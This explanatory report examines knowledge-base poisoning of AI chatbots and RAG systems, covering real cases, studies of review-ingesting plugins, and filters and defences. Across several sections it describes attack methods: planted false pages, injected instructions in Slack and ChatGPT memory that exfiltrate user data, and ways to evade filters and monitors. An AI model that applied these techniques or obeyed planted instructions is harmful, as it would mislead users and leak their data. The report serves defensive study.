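Reddit took no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the community is clearly satire, so Reddit's policy wouldn't generally treat its posts as misleading. The surrounding posts make the joke obvious to people who visit the subreddit, but a retriever may pass on a single post without them. The spokesperson also said that recent improvements block 23 million spam views a day, have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments, and have cut users' exposure to spam by 20%. These figures don't measure how much spam remains or how much of it targets AI systems.

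### Pages the author owns

In early 2026, the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", that described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked him first. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had received a tip about people manipulating AI tools this way and wanted to see how easy it was. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he reports that the work took 20 minutes and that both ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim. The claim appeared in answers in less than 24 hours, according to India TV's summary of the BBC's reporting.

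The subject was easy to dominate. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed practically no searches for it. Once the case was publicized, the systems soon had other material to retrieve. A reader's comment under *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a blog post about the case by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes an answer from the chatbot Grok, which by 25 February was describing the article as deliberately fake.

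In an experiment closer to a commercial attack, the marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant brand called Morrowen. She bought a web address for it on 2 July 2026 for $11.25 and built a three-page website in about an hour, according to it-daily's *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*. She also published an article on the newsletter platform Substack. About three weeks later, ChatGPT began recommending the brand. Burke revealed the experiment in the business magazine Inc., and MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) quotes her as saying she "didn't spam Reddit".

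The effect was narrow. Dataiads, a vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, reports that ChatGPT put Morrowen first in all four answers to two very specific queries. On 13 broader queries, the established brand Native remained dominant, and Claude and Gemini never named Morrowen. Four answers are too few for a reliable rate. Even if ChatGPT named Morrowen only half the time, independently on each try, all four answers would name the brand in one out of sixteen such tests.

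An experiment by Ahrefs, which sells search engine optimization tools, also used a community page. The company invented a brand and spread false stories about it through a blog, Reddit and Medium, a site where anyone can publish articles, alongside an official FAQ. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* reports that Perplexity and Grok repeated fake founders and locations as facts. Gemini and Google's AI Mode gave sceptical answers at first but later presented the story from Medium and Reddit as true. ChatGPT cited the FAQ in most of its answers. Claude couldn't access any of the material and kept answering that the brand didn't exist.

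ChatGPT may have resisted these stories because the FAQ gave it a better source, whereas the only information about Morrowen came from Burke. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the Reddit post, since the false stories appeared in three places.

A company can also influence answers without hiding its identity. Search Engine Journal relays a report that Shopify publishes dozens of lists of the best e-commerce platforms, all ranking Shopify first, and that ChatGPT cites these lists when it recommends Shopify. If Shopify publishes them under its own name, this is advertising rather than poisoning. But someone who reads only ChatGPT's answer may not realise that the evidence comes from Shopify itself.

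Scammers have also used their own websites. TalkAndroid's *Fake Retail Sites Slip Into ChatGPT Shopping Results* reports that scammers made copycat sites of the British retailer Russell & Bromley after it went bust in January 2026 and Next absorbed it. OpenAI reportedly removed some of the flagged sites from ChatGPT's shopping results.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, drawing on reporting by the Guardian, describes an Israeli-funded website that posed as a US think tank to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. The site published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days, and none named an author. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a US foreign policy think tank, wrote that an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. These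 details establish an attempt to influence chatbots. Showing that it succeeded would require evidence from the chatbots' answers, such as citations of the site or details found only there.

### An open upload

Preprint servers publish research papers before peer review. Like forums, they accept text from outsiders, but the papers look like scholarship. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team used a preprint server to test chatbots with "bixonimania", an invented eye condition supposedly caused by looking at screens. They uploaded two bogus studies to Preprints.org and wrote a blog post on Medium, according to Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease*.

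The bixonimania papers contained deliberate warning signs for human readers, such as a psychiatric term for an eye condition. Smithsonian Magazine reports that ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania to users who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Mochizuki and colleagues' classification treats academic sources as hard to infiltrate, so these papers would probably have counted as high-barrier.

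Osmanovic Thunström seems to have had training data in mind. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she was thinking of Common Crawl, a large web archive that AI developers use for training. She invented a university and a researcher because she expected text from academic sources to carry more weight. But the papers were also on the public web, where a chatbot with a search tool could have fetched them.

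### Retrieval or training

Commentators often blame training data even when retrieval is the more likely cause. Schneier's title attributes the hot-dog case to training data, but Germain, according to Futurism, explains that the trick targets how AI tools search the web for information missing from their training data. The AI-generated explanation in OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) also appears to attribute the false story to training data.

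Deleting a page corrects a wrong answer only if retrieval caused the error. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*), so it presumably corrected the rabies answer without retraining any of them.

Timing can help to separate the causes, because developers usually need months to train and release a model.

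| Case | Channel | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-dog article | Author's own website | Retrieval, because answers changed within a day |
| Morrowen deodorant | Author's own website and newsletter | Retrieval, because ChatGPT was browsing the web and named the brand within weeks |
| Trump rabies story | Reddit joke, then an article on another site | Retrieval, because the answer cited the article within 18 days of the supposed death |
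| Bixonimania | Preprint server and blog post | Unclear, because the text could have reached ChatGPT by either route |

DuckDuckGo's help pages support the third entry. According to them, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and generates answers from the sources it cites.

A unique detail can also help identify the source of an answer. Search Engine Journal reports that Nectiv, a marketing agency, published a page for AI systems saying that the agency works with brands earning above $30 million in annual recurring revenue, a qualification that appeared nowhere else on its website. Within 48 hours, ChatGPT was citing the page and repeating the agency's description of itself. An experimenter could similarly include a harmless invented detail in a planted comment and check whether it appears in answers.

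### Why the cases give no success rate

The success rate of these attacks is hard to calculate because failed attempts rarely become public. Germain would have had much less of a story if no chatbot had repeated his article. A company that secretly posts on Reddit has no reason to publish its results, whether or not the posts work.

In a related attack, a hidden instruction tells an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 attempts from 31 companies in 60 days, according to Search Engine Journal. This attack targets the assistant's saved memory of a user rather than a shared collection of documents, and the count doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

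The successes also involve unusually easy questions. Nobody else had ranked journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and no independent source had reviewed Morrowen. Marketers who spoke to Digiday disagree about harder targets. Jordan Parkes of ZeroClick Labs warned that competitors can damage a brand's reputation in ChatGPT. Charlie Terry, who runs the agency CEEK, said that manipulating answers about established brands is far harder than many people assume, because models combine many sources. Native's continued lead on the broad deodorant queries fits Terry's view, but this is one example, and the attacker had only a small website and a newsletter article.

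### Google's spam policy and other responses

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover all of Google Search, including generative AI responses (*Latest documentation updates*, 2026). Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example of spam. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

Google said this wasn't a change of approach, according to India TV. The same day, Google published a guide to optimising content for its AI features, so it evidently doesn't object to all GEO.

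Google's existing policies prohibit several methods used to poison knowledge bases, including buying expired domains to manipulate rankings, posting spam on forums, and publishing fake customer-support details for a real business. A fake support number could be especially harmful in an AI answer because the user might call it without visiting the source page.

But the penalties work poorly against planted comments. If a company promotes itself in someone else's Reddit thread, Google can demote the thread, but that also makes the honest comments harder to find. The company still has its own website and can post elsewhere.

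Google also has a rule against publishing on an established site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but it lists forums and comment sections as examples of what the rule allows. Google generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, which probably helps a new thread on a respected forum.

In March 2026, Google expanded the labels that forums can use to describe the structure of their comment threads, so that its ingestion systems misread the threads less often. This could help against forged comments like those in the Ask Astro audit, provided the forum's software writes the labels and commenters can't alter them.

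These rules apply only to Google Search. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't discuss their defences when the BBC asked, according to India TV. Researchers have noticed chatbots adding warnings or skipping questionable sites, but without details from the companies, outsiders can't tell how consistently the chatbots do this.

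## Do community-submission features make the attack surface unbounded?

Google can demote a Reddit thread, but it doesn't decide who comments there. A company with its own chatbot often has more control, because it runs the review form or support desk whose text the chatbot reads. A system's "attack surface" is all the places where an outsider can try to get data into or out of it. There is a serious argument that opening a knowledge base to public submissions makes this surface unlimited, so that no amount of checking could cover it.

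### Features that take in outsiders' text

| Feature | Who can usually write to it | Who else sees the text |
|---|---|---|
| Product reviews and comments | Customers, or any visitor | Everyone |
| Support tickets and contact forms | Anyone with a question | Staff |
| Issue trackers and question-and-answer sites | Anyone with a free account | Everyone |
| Workplace messages and shared documents | Colleagues | Colleagues with access |
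| Code and documentation registries | Registered developers | Everyone |
| Saved answers and agent memory | The assistant, based on text it has read | Often nobody |

Other readers can dispute a false public review, but usually only staff see a support ticket. They read it to solve the customer's problem, not to check whether it would make a good reference document. If the company later indexes its old tickets, it may include false statements that nobody has checked.

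Registries carry a different risk because a poisoned entry can influence the code a model writes, and a developer may then run that code. Xu and colleagues list two such attacks, which steer code-writing models through poisoned examples, documentation or dependencies (outside packages a program relies on).

*RAG security* (Schneider, 2026) describes an attack on Slack's AI assistant that security researchers demonstrated in August 2024. Someone could post instructions in a public Slack channel, and the assistant might retrieve them while answering a colleague's question. It could then produce a phishing link that leaked data from the conversation. The attacker needed an account in the same workspace. Slack patched the problem the day it acknowledged it and reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

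Attackers can poison an agent's memory without a submission form. A month after the Slack disclosure, the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page or document could get ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory. In later conversations, those instructions made ChatGPT send the user's messages to the attacker's server. An operator who lists only the forms that outsiders can fill in would miss this route, because the assistant makes the entry.

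### The study behind the 13% figure

Articles on RAG security sometimes report that 13% of e-commerce sites are open to poisoning. The figure comes from *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), which studied 17 plugins that let website owners add a ready-made chatbot. The study found these plugins on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 copy of the web, and on 17,474 sites by April 2025. Many of the plugins regularly copy the website's visible text into the chatbot's knowledge base. In local tests, 15 of the 17 took in customer reviews and similar text along with the owner's own.

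To find out how often this happens, Kaya and colleagues randomly selected 100 e-commerce sites with a working chatbot that used the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers submit reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots up to five questions about existing reviews, such as why a named customer had complained about a particular product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, which showed that customers' text was reaching the model.

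The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be between about 8% and 21%. The figure also applies only to shops with this plugin, although the paper's abstract refers to e-commerce websites in general, most of which may have no chatbot. For shops that have this chatbot and display reviews, the more relevant rate is 13 out of 36, or 36%.

Kaya and colleagues think they undercounted, because some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers and because the test covered only reviews. Contact forms, social media feeds, wiki pages, guest blog posts and support threads can also put outsiders' text on a website.

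None of the 13 cases involved an attack, since the researchers planted nothing and relied on existing reviews. tianpan.co's *The Attack Vector You Ship With Every Open RAG System* gets this wrong when it cites the 13% as 2024 research and adds that attackers post malicious reviews knowing that RAG systems will collect them. The study shows that attackers could use this route, but not that anyone has. Kaya and colleagues reported the risk to the makers of the two most widely used plugins, and neither had taken steps to reduce it when the paper came out.

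### The argument for an unbounded surface

The argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can submit text, cheaply and repeatedly.
2. The retriever can return an entry for any question it resembles, wherever its author posted it.
3. Nobody can list all the questions that users might ask, and many of those questions have few honest passages to compete with a false one.
4. No automatic check reliably tells false text from true.

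It follows, supposedly, that no finite amount of review can cover every attack.

Fewer systems are open to anyone than the argument suggests. In Kaya and colleagues' sample, 59 of the 100 shops didn't accept reviews, and the Slack attack needed a workspace account. But where submission is open, an attack on one question takes few texts. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) filled a retriever's top ten results with ten short texts. They point out that this number doesn't rise as the knowledge base grows, because the texts compete only with passages close to the target question. Attacking many unrelated questions takes many more texts.

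The claim about retrieval is true of a system that keeps everything in one index and ranks it by similarity. In such a system, a complaint in a water bottle's reviews could appear in an answer about the shop's refund policy. The claim isn't true of every design. One plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study can copy the page the visitor is viewing into the chatbot's context. Through that feature, a review can affect any question asked on its own page, even one it doesn't resemble, but not questions asked on other pages.

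Even in a single index, each entry is retrieved for only a limited range of questions. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* tested poisoned texts, written for eight questions at a time, in a collection of 600 newsgroup posts. The retriever returned poison for 75–88% of the questions it was written for, 12–38% of other questions on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated ones. So the second premise holds, but the questions an entry resembles are usually only a small part of what people ask.

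### Whether the questions can be listed

Pathak and Sharma tested a defence in which the operator keeps a set of sample questions, called sentinels, and counts how many of them would retrieve each new document. The operator then rejects documents with unusually high counts. This is meant to stop broad attacks like Zhong and colleagues', in which one passage is retrieved for almost every question. It does little against a text aimed at one question, because few sentinels would retrieve it.

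The researchers then strengthened the defence with checks for groups of new documents that resemble one another or match the same sentinel questions. An attacker who planned for these checks could still take 88% of the top ten when the defence used 1,114 sentinels. Using 5,570 sentinels reduced that share to about 44%.

Research on defences also lags on this problem. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 64 attack papers study attacks meant to work across questions or records that the attacker can't name in advance. Only two of the 56 defence papers address such attacks, and both cover protecting private data rather than keeping answers accurate.

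However, an operator can protect the important questions without foreseeing every one. Kaya and colleagues extracted the instructions of 219 live chatbots, and 97% included a rule to decline questions outside the chatbot's purpose. A shop's owner can't predict how customers will ask about refunds, but does know that false answers about refund terms, payment details and safety warnings would be harmful. The chatbot could use only the shop's own pages to answer questions on those subjects. The third premise is true of how people word their questions, but a company can often list the subjects it most needs to protect.

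### Whether an automatic check can work

The undecidability argument from Trail of Bits shows only that no filter can be perfect, so the fourth premise needs evidence about how well actual filters work.

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* tested a filter that looks for repetition within a text and measures how far the text is from existing posts. The filter caught 125 of 128 poisoned texts made with the method it was designed to detect, but it also wrongly rejected 65 of 320 honest texts. It caught only 4 of 64 poisoned texts that were disguised with natural-sounding text at the end. A high detection rate for known attacks can therefore be a poor predictor of how well a filter will detect a new one.

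Pathak and Sharma make a stronger claim, that every filter of a certain class must fail. The class consists of filters that decide at the time of submission using only the embeddings of the new documents and the sentinels. Their proof sets a limit on how well such a filter can do:

$$\text{share of attacks caught} - \text{share of honest uploads flagged} \le \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B})$$

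$\mathcal{A}$ is the distribution of batches that an attacker might upload, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the distribution of honest batches. The total variation distance (TV) between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.05, a filter that flags 1% of honest batches can catch at most 6% of attack batches.

This is a standard result about telling two distributions apart. The important question is whether the distance between them is close to zero, which only experiments can show. Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on every measurement they could think of. When set to wrongly flag 1% of honest uploads, it caught 4.2% of the attacks.

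But this result depends heavily on which honest uploads the researchers chose for comparison. The classifier perfectly separated the attacks from real documents, including those on niche topics, when the documents' embeddings were left in place. It failed only when the researchers moved the embeddings of real batches of documents to the places where an attack can get past the sentinels. The 4.2% is realistic if honest contributors often upload material there, but a filter could catch far more if they rarely do. A better classifier might also succeed where this one failed.

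The proof doesn't cover filters that read the text or check who wrote it, although the paper's abstract refers to every ingestion-time filter. In Pathak and Sharma's full test, ten new documents all gave the same made-up code as the correct answer, and the system repeated it for 88% of the target questions. The texts were fluent enough to pass a filter for improbable wording, but a person or a language model reading all ten together might well have detected that they made the same strange claim.

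They also built a monitor that tracks which questions retrieve new documents. It flags a group of recent texts that dominate the results for one question and hardly appear for any other. In their test, it caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1% of honest cases. An attacker who knew about the monitor could evade it by waiting until the texts were no longer recent, or by submitting related questions to make the texts look popular.

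The fourth premise is therefore only partly established. Filters do fail against attacks their designers didn't expect, but the closest result to a proof that they must fail applies only to filters that ignore the words.

### Unlimited entries, limited harm

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. No finite review covers every possible spam email either, yet email is still usable. The number of harmful texts that someone could submit has no limit, but the harm they can do in a day does:

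$$H = \sum_q n_q\, p_q\, c_q$$

For each question $q$, $n_q is the number of times users ask it per day, $p_q$ is the chance that the attack makes the answer false, and $c_q$ is the average harm from a false answer. More poisoned texts can raise $p_q$, but never above 1. A text about a question that nobody asks does no harm, even if the retriever would easily find it.

An attack on a question with few honest passages may be more likely to succeed but still do less harm if few people ask that question. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of changing the answer about a discontinued product, which one customer a month asks about, and a 2% chance of changing the answer about refunds, which 200 customers a day ask about. On average, the first attack produces about one false answer a month and the second about 120. The obscure question would matter more only if a wrong answer to it were much more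 harmful, for example because the product could catch fire.

The model also reads only $k$ passages. In Pathak and Sharma's experiments, each extra document took one more of the $k$ places in the results until none were left, and further documents then added nothing for that question. This limits the harm per question, but the attacker can target other questions, so total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of successful submissions.

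Competition from honest text gives limited protection during retrieval. When Pathak and Sharma placed embeddings directly in the index, the attacker's embeddings had a similarity of about 0.98 to the target question, while the tenth-best honest passage scored about 0.68. When they had to find real words to match those embeddings, the average similarity fell to 0.77, which was still usually high enough for the text to be retrieved. Honest passages give more protection once the model reads them, although an attacker can write a single text to discredit them. On some topics, systems also use so few public contributions that a planted text rarely reaches the model.

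Accounts and moderation can make attacks expensive, but the expense varies widely between features. If a shop accepts reviews only from buyers, an attacker must make at least one purchase with each new account. A contact form may be free to use, and the attacker never learns whether anyone deleted the message.

Saved answers are the main exception to these limits. If a system stores its own answers and later retrieves them, one poisoned review could lead to many stored answers, each apparently written by the company's assistant. Deleting the review wouldn't remove them. The harm on any one day would still be limited, but it could keep growing without further effort by the attacker.

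### How much work a filter leaves

Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 submissions a day, of which 10 are malicious. A filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The daily number of flagged entries is

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990 = 9.5 + 199.8 \approx 209$$

Only 9.5 of these, or 4.5%, are malicious. The filter misses one malicious entry every two days on average, so about 15 get through in 30 days.

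The filter still greatly reduces the review work. If checking an entry takes one minute, reviewing everything would take 167 hours a day, or the full working day of 21 people. Reviewing only the flagged entries takes about three and a half hours. However, more than 19 out of 20 flags are false alarms, which makes it tempting for reviewers to approve entries without reading them closely. If they wrongly approve one in ten of the malicious entries the filter caught, the number that get through in 30 days rises from 15 to about 44.

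The next table repeats the calculation with the rates that *Bounded Provisional Visibility* measured for its filter. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Filter | Entries flagged per day | Malicious share of flagged entries | Malicious entries missed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 209 | 4.5% | 15 |
| Measured filter, attack it was designed for | 2,039 | 0.5% | 7 |
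| Measured filter, disguised attack | 2,030 | 0.03% | 281 |

These are only illustrations, because the filter's error rates come from a small test and would differ on another site, but they show that both kinds of error matter. The measured filter misses fewer malicious entries than the hypothetical one when facing the attack it was designed for, but it creates about ten times as much work for reviewers. It creates just as much work when facing the disguised attack and catches almost nothing.

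The calculation also assumes the attacker stops after ten texts. If the filter misses 5% of poisoned texts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who keeps submitting different versions of the same claim has a better than even chance of getting one through by the 14th attempt. But if the platform responds to a flagged text by closing the account and looking more closely at similar submissions, the attacker may not reach the 14th attempt.

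### Controls on admission

Operators can reduce how many malicious entries get into the knowledge base and how long they stay there, but most of the available controls delay honest contributions or exclude some of them.

| Control | Cost in freshness | Cost in coverage | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding new entries for review | Seconds for a program, perhaps days for people | Honest entries that fail the check | Delay and exposure, in small collections |
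| Contributor reputation | Newcomers' entries wait | Knowledge from people who post only once | Little for RAG systems |
| Quotas | Frequent contributors wait | Some large honest uploads | How many texts an attack needs, but not whether quotas stop it |
| Separate indexes by trust level | None after sorting | Answers found only in public text | Sorting accuracy, on ten shops |
| Provenance labels | Almost none | None if the operator excludes nothing | Effect on planted commands, but not on false claims |
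| Deletion that reaches the index | None | Honest text removed along with the poison | Delay and accidental removal |

The best measurements are for holding entries back. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* compared four policies while the program that checks new entries was overloaded. It first used a perfect checker so that the policies differed only in timing. The figures below are for newsgroup posts.

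| Policy | Poisoned retrievals (median) |
|---|---|
| Show entries without checking them | 49 |
| Show entries while the check runs | 34 |
| Show entries for one second, then hide them until they pass | 7 |
| Show entries only after they pass | 0 |

The strictest policy delayed honest entries by 6.3 seconds under this load, or 0.62 seconds when the checker kept up. The one-second policy made them available within three milliseconds, but under overload every honest entry then disappeared while it waited for its check, typically for about five seconds. Its advantage is a guaranteed limit on how long an unchecked entry can stay visible:

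$$E_u \le T_p + \delta_{\text{hide}}$$

$E_u$ is how long an unchecked entry is visible, $T_p$ is how long it is permitted to be visible (one second here), and $\delta_{\text{hide}}$ is how long the system takes to hide it. The time limit works only if a separate program enforces it. When the same queue handled both checks and deadlines, an overload delayed the deadlines too, so an attacker could keep a poisoned entry visible by flooding the site with harmless submissions.

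Holding entries back until they are checked doesn't help if the check then passes a poisoned one. When the researchers replaced the perfect checker with their real filter, it approved 38 poisoned entries in a run of 300 submissions. All 38 were still visible at the end, even under the policy of hiding each entry until it passes. The delay is a few seconds only if a program does the checking, since review by people could take a day or more.

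Some Wikipedia editions already apply this control using human reviewers. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) describes FlaggedRevs, software that shows readers the latest approved version of a page rather than the newest one. It holds edits based on contributor reputation, so edits by trusted users appear immediately and edits by less trusted users wait for someone to check them.

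FlaggedRevs has been difficult to run. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), some wikis showed the unapproved version by default, which removed almost all the protection and gave experienced editors less reason to review edits. FlaggedRevs also changed the workflow for moderators who rely on other tools to find and revert vandalism. English Wikipedia uses a related system, Pending Changes, mainly to protect pages that have already been vandalized repeatedly. That would do little to stop someone who plants one well-written sentence on a rarely edited page. However, an operator indexing a wiki that uses FlaggedRevs could take only approved versions, whatever the wiki shows its readers.

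Requiring reputation makes an attacker spend time building up an account or money buying one. It also delays customers who join a forum solely to report a fault that nobody else has noticed, and such reports are much of the reason to index a forum. A good record doesn't guarantee honest intentions. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* cites a study in which an insider with valid credentials was as successful when the system checked only credentials as when it had no defence.

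Quotas stop people from submitting as often as they like. If each account may add two entries a day, an attacker with 50 accounts can add at most 3,000 in 30 days. This limits large campaigns, but Pathak and Sharma needed only ten texts to control the answer to one question, and a good single-text attack needs one. Pathak and Sharma argue that an attacker could spread the ten texts over several accounts and post them gradually, although they didn't test this. They did find that if the operator splits the knowledge base across several servers and each server checks only its own share for coordinated uploads, an attacker can evade the checks by putting one text on each server.

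Operators can't easily tell public text from official text after a plugin has reduced a page to plain text. Kaya and colleagues built a tool, UGCBuster, that identifies the public text before this happens. Reviews usually sit in their own section of a page's code, so the tool asks a language model to find sections with signs such as usernames and timestamps. On three pages from each of ten real shops, it found all the right sections and made one false identification. It cost about $0.05 a page, or about $50 for a shop with 1,000 pages. The test didn't measure how much less helpful the chatbots would be without the reviews.

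An operator who wants to keep the reviews can put them in a second index. For the similar problem of keeping different customers' documents apart, Schneider compares separate indexes, which cost more to run, with a single index that has a permission filter on every search, which fails if a developer forgets the filter somewhere. The system could search the official index first and turn to the reviews only when it finds nothing. This would keep planted text out of answers about refund terms and safety warnings, but an attacker could still target questions that no official page answers, where a false review has the least competition.

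Labels that record where a text came from are easy to add, but many systems discard this information. Seven of the plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study gave retrieved text to the model as a system message, the kind developers use for their own instructions, so a customer's review had the same authority as instructions from the site's owner. Kaya and colleagues tested the effect in a simulated shop for Nalgene water bottles, where a planted comment told the chatbot to search for a competitor's products. Averaged over 11 models with the least restrictive instructions, the attack succeeded about 40% of the time when the plugin added the comment to the system message, and 13% when it marked the comment as the output of a tool. These figures are for a planted command, not a false claim. If a review falsely says that a bottle leaks, the model can learn from a correct label that a customer wrote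 it, but not whether it is true.

Deleting a poisoned entry limits how long an attack lasts after someone notices it, provided the deletion also covers backups. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* advises operators to keep a record of every withdrawn entry for as long as any backup might contain it, and to apply that record whenever they restore or rebuild the database. Otherwise, recovering from an ordinary disk failure could restore the poisoned text.

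## Defences that act after retrieval

Some poisoned texts will get past any admission check, so operators may also want a defence that works on the passages the retriever returns. Such a defence can't directly identify false passages, so it has to rely on the assumption that poisoned text looks abnormal, that unpoisoned passages outnumber it, or that it works by changing how the model reads the passages around it. Each assumption holds for some attacks, and an attacker who knows which one a system relies on can try to violate that assumption.

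### Text that looks abnormal

Perplexity filters catch gibberish like Zhong and colleagues' passages but not plain prose like the planted Reddit snippets. Zou and colleagues considered perplexity filtering, removing duplicate texts and paraphrasing as defences against their own attack. In paraphrasing, the system rewords the user's question before searching, which is meant to stop it from exactly matching the copy at the start of each poisoned text.

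Paraphrasing isn't enough, because many of the false passages also worked without a copy of the question. Removing duplicates doesn't stop an attacker who has a language model write each text from scratch.

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider these measures too weak and look for a different sign of abnormality. A poisoned text has to match the question and also push an answer, so it tends to pack words related to both into a small space. Their filter, FilterRAG, has a small language model answer the question from each passage separately. It then calculates

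$$\text{density}(d) = \frac{\text{occurrences in } d \text{ of words similar to the question or the answer}}{\text{number of different words in } d}$$

and removes passages that score 0.2 or more. Suppose the false Willoughby passage has 40 different words, and words like "Willoughby", "Hugh" and "Grant" occur 12 times in all. It scores 0.3, and FilterRAG removes it. An honest film review with 90 different words and nine such occurrences scores 0.1 and stays.

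On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, FilterRAG reduced the attack success rate from 93% to 9%. The system answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% when there were no poisoned texts. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, feeds several measurements into a trained classifier, and with it the system answered 90% correctly. With LLaMA-3, ML-FilterRAG answered 54% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 67% for the unpoisoned system. The paper's conclusion that the gap to an unpoisoned system is at most 0.2% is therefore true only of the best results.

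The test was also artificial, because each question came with two poisoned passages and two clean ones, and the filter had to keep two. Edemacu and colleagues didn't test the filter on questions without an attack, so its effect on ordinary use is unknown. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, lowering it to 0.1 cut accuracy from 84% to 62%, and raising it to 0.5 increased the ASR from 9% to 54%.

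The filter was not tested against an attacker who knew about it, but evading it looks easy. In Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, most of each text is ordinary background, which would lower the text's density. The filter might also remove a legitimate FAQ entry that repeats the question and answers it in one line, because that entry would have a high density.

### Poisoned texts that resemble one another

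Other filters look for abnormal groups. An attacker who plants five texts for one question usually ends up with five similar embeddings, whereas honest passages on the subject are more varied. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, retrieve ten passages instead of five, remove near-copies, and group the rest by similarity. Each group of at least three passages gets a suspicion score:

$$S_i = \cos(q, \mu_i)\cdot\log(|C_i|+1)\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_i+\epsilon}$$

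Here $q$ is the question's embedding, $\mu_i$ is the average embedding of group $i$, $|C_i|$ is the number of passages in it, and $\sigma_i$ is their average distance from $\mu_i$. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A group scores highly if it is relevant, large and tightly packed. GuardRAG deletes the highest-scoring group and passes the remaining passages to the model.

GuardRAG reduced the ASR from 77% to 6% on HotpotQA, using Llama-2-13B and five poisoned texts per question. Jiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker wrote 15 texts for each question and used GuardRAG's feedback to choose five that were less alike. The ASR with GuardRAG then rose to 23%, still well below the 77% without it.

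In a milder test, they split the five texts into a set of three and a set of two that were supposed to differ in meaning. The ASR was again 6%, but this is weak evidence. GuardRAG deletes only one group, yet it removed 99% of the poisoned texts, so the two sets evidently landed in the same group almost every time.

GuardRAG's main weakness is that it counts agreement between passages as a sign of poisoning. Its accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 72% when Jiao and colleagues added honest passages that paraphrased one another, much as news reports of the same event would. The defence also does little against a single poisoned text, which it can remove only if the text happens to be grouped with at least two honest passages.

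BiRD, the defence by Gao and colleagues, uses the retriever's rankings to find similar groups. It takes each retrieved passage $d$, searches the knowledge base with that passage as the query, and compares the result with the ranking for the user's question $q$:

$$S(d) = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(q,d)}{1-\rho_d}$$

$\rho_d$ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two searches put their shared passages in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Poisoned texts lie close to the question and to one another, so searching with one of them tends to give the same ranking as searching with the question. A passage whose similarity to the question is 0.8 scores 1 when $\rho_d$ is 0.2 but 4 when $\rho_d$ is 0.8. BiRD removes passages that score above 2.5.

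In the best case, with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the ASR fell from 93% to 6%. (The paper's abstract gives the largest reduction as 54%, but its results show this drop of 87 points.) However, accuracy on clean questions fell from 77% to 62%, which was lower than the 71% achieved under attack, possibly because when no poisoned texts are present, the passages that look most suspicious are the legitimate ones that match the question best. Across all 27 combinations of model, retriever and dataset, the loss in accuracy on clean questions ranged from zero to 22 percentage points.

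BiRD made almost no difference to the success of prompt injections, and Gao and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about it.

A single poisoned text can also stand out by its retrieval score, because a text that opens with the user's question often scores far above the unpoisoned passages. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a detector that makes the system refuse to answer if the retrieval scores show an unusual gap. On HotpotQA with one poisoned text per question, it blocked 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer. With five per question, it blocked none of 96, because all five retrieved passages were poisoned and scored similarly, leaving no gap to detect.

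The score-gap detector and GuardRAG therefore miss opposite kinds of attack, and an operator could run both. Two poisoned texts might still get through, because they are too few for GuardRAG to treat as a group and their scores may be too similar to leave a gap.

### Text that honest passages outnumber

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats agreement among passages as evidence that an answer is correct. The model answers the question several times, each time from a single passage or small group of passages, and the system combines the answers. In the simplest version, each passage gets one vote.

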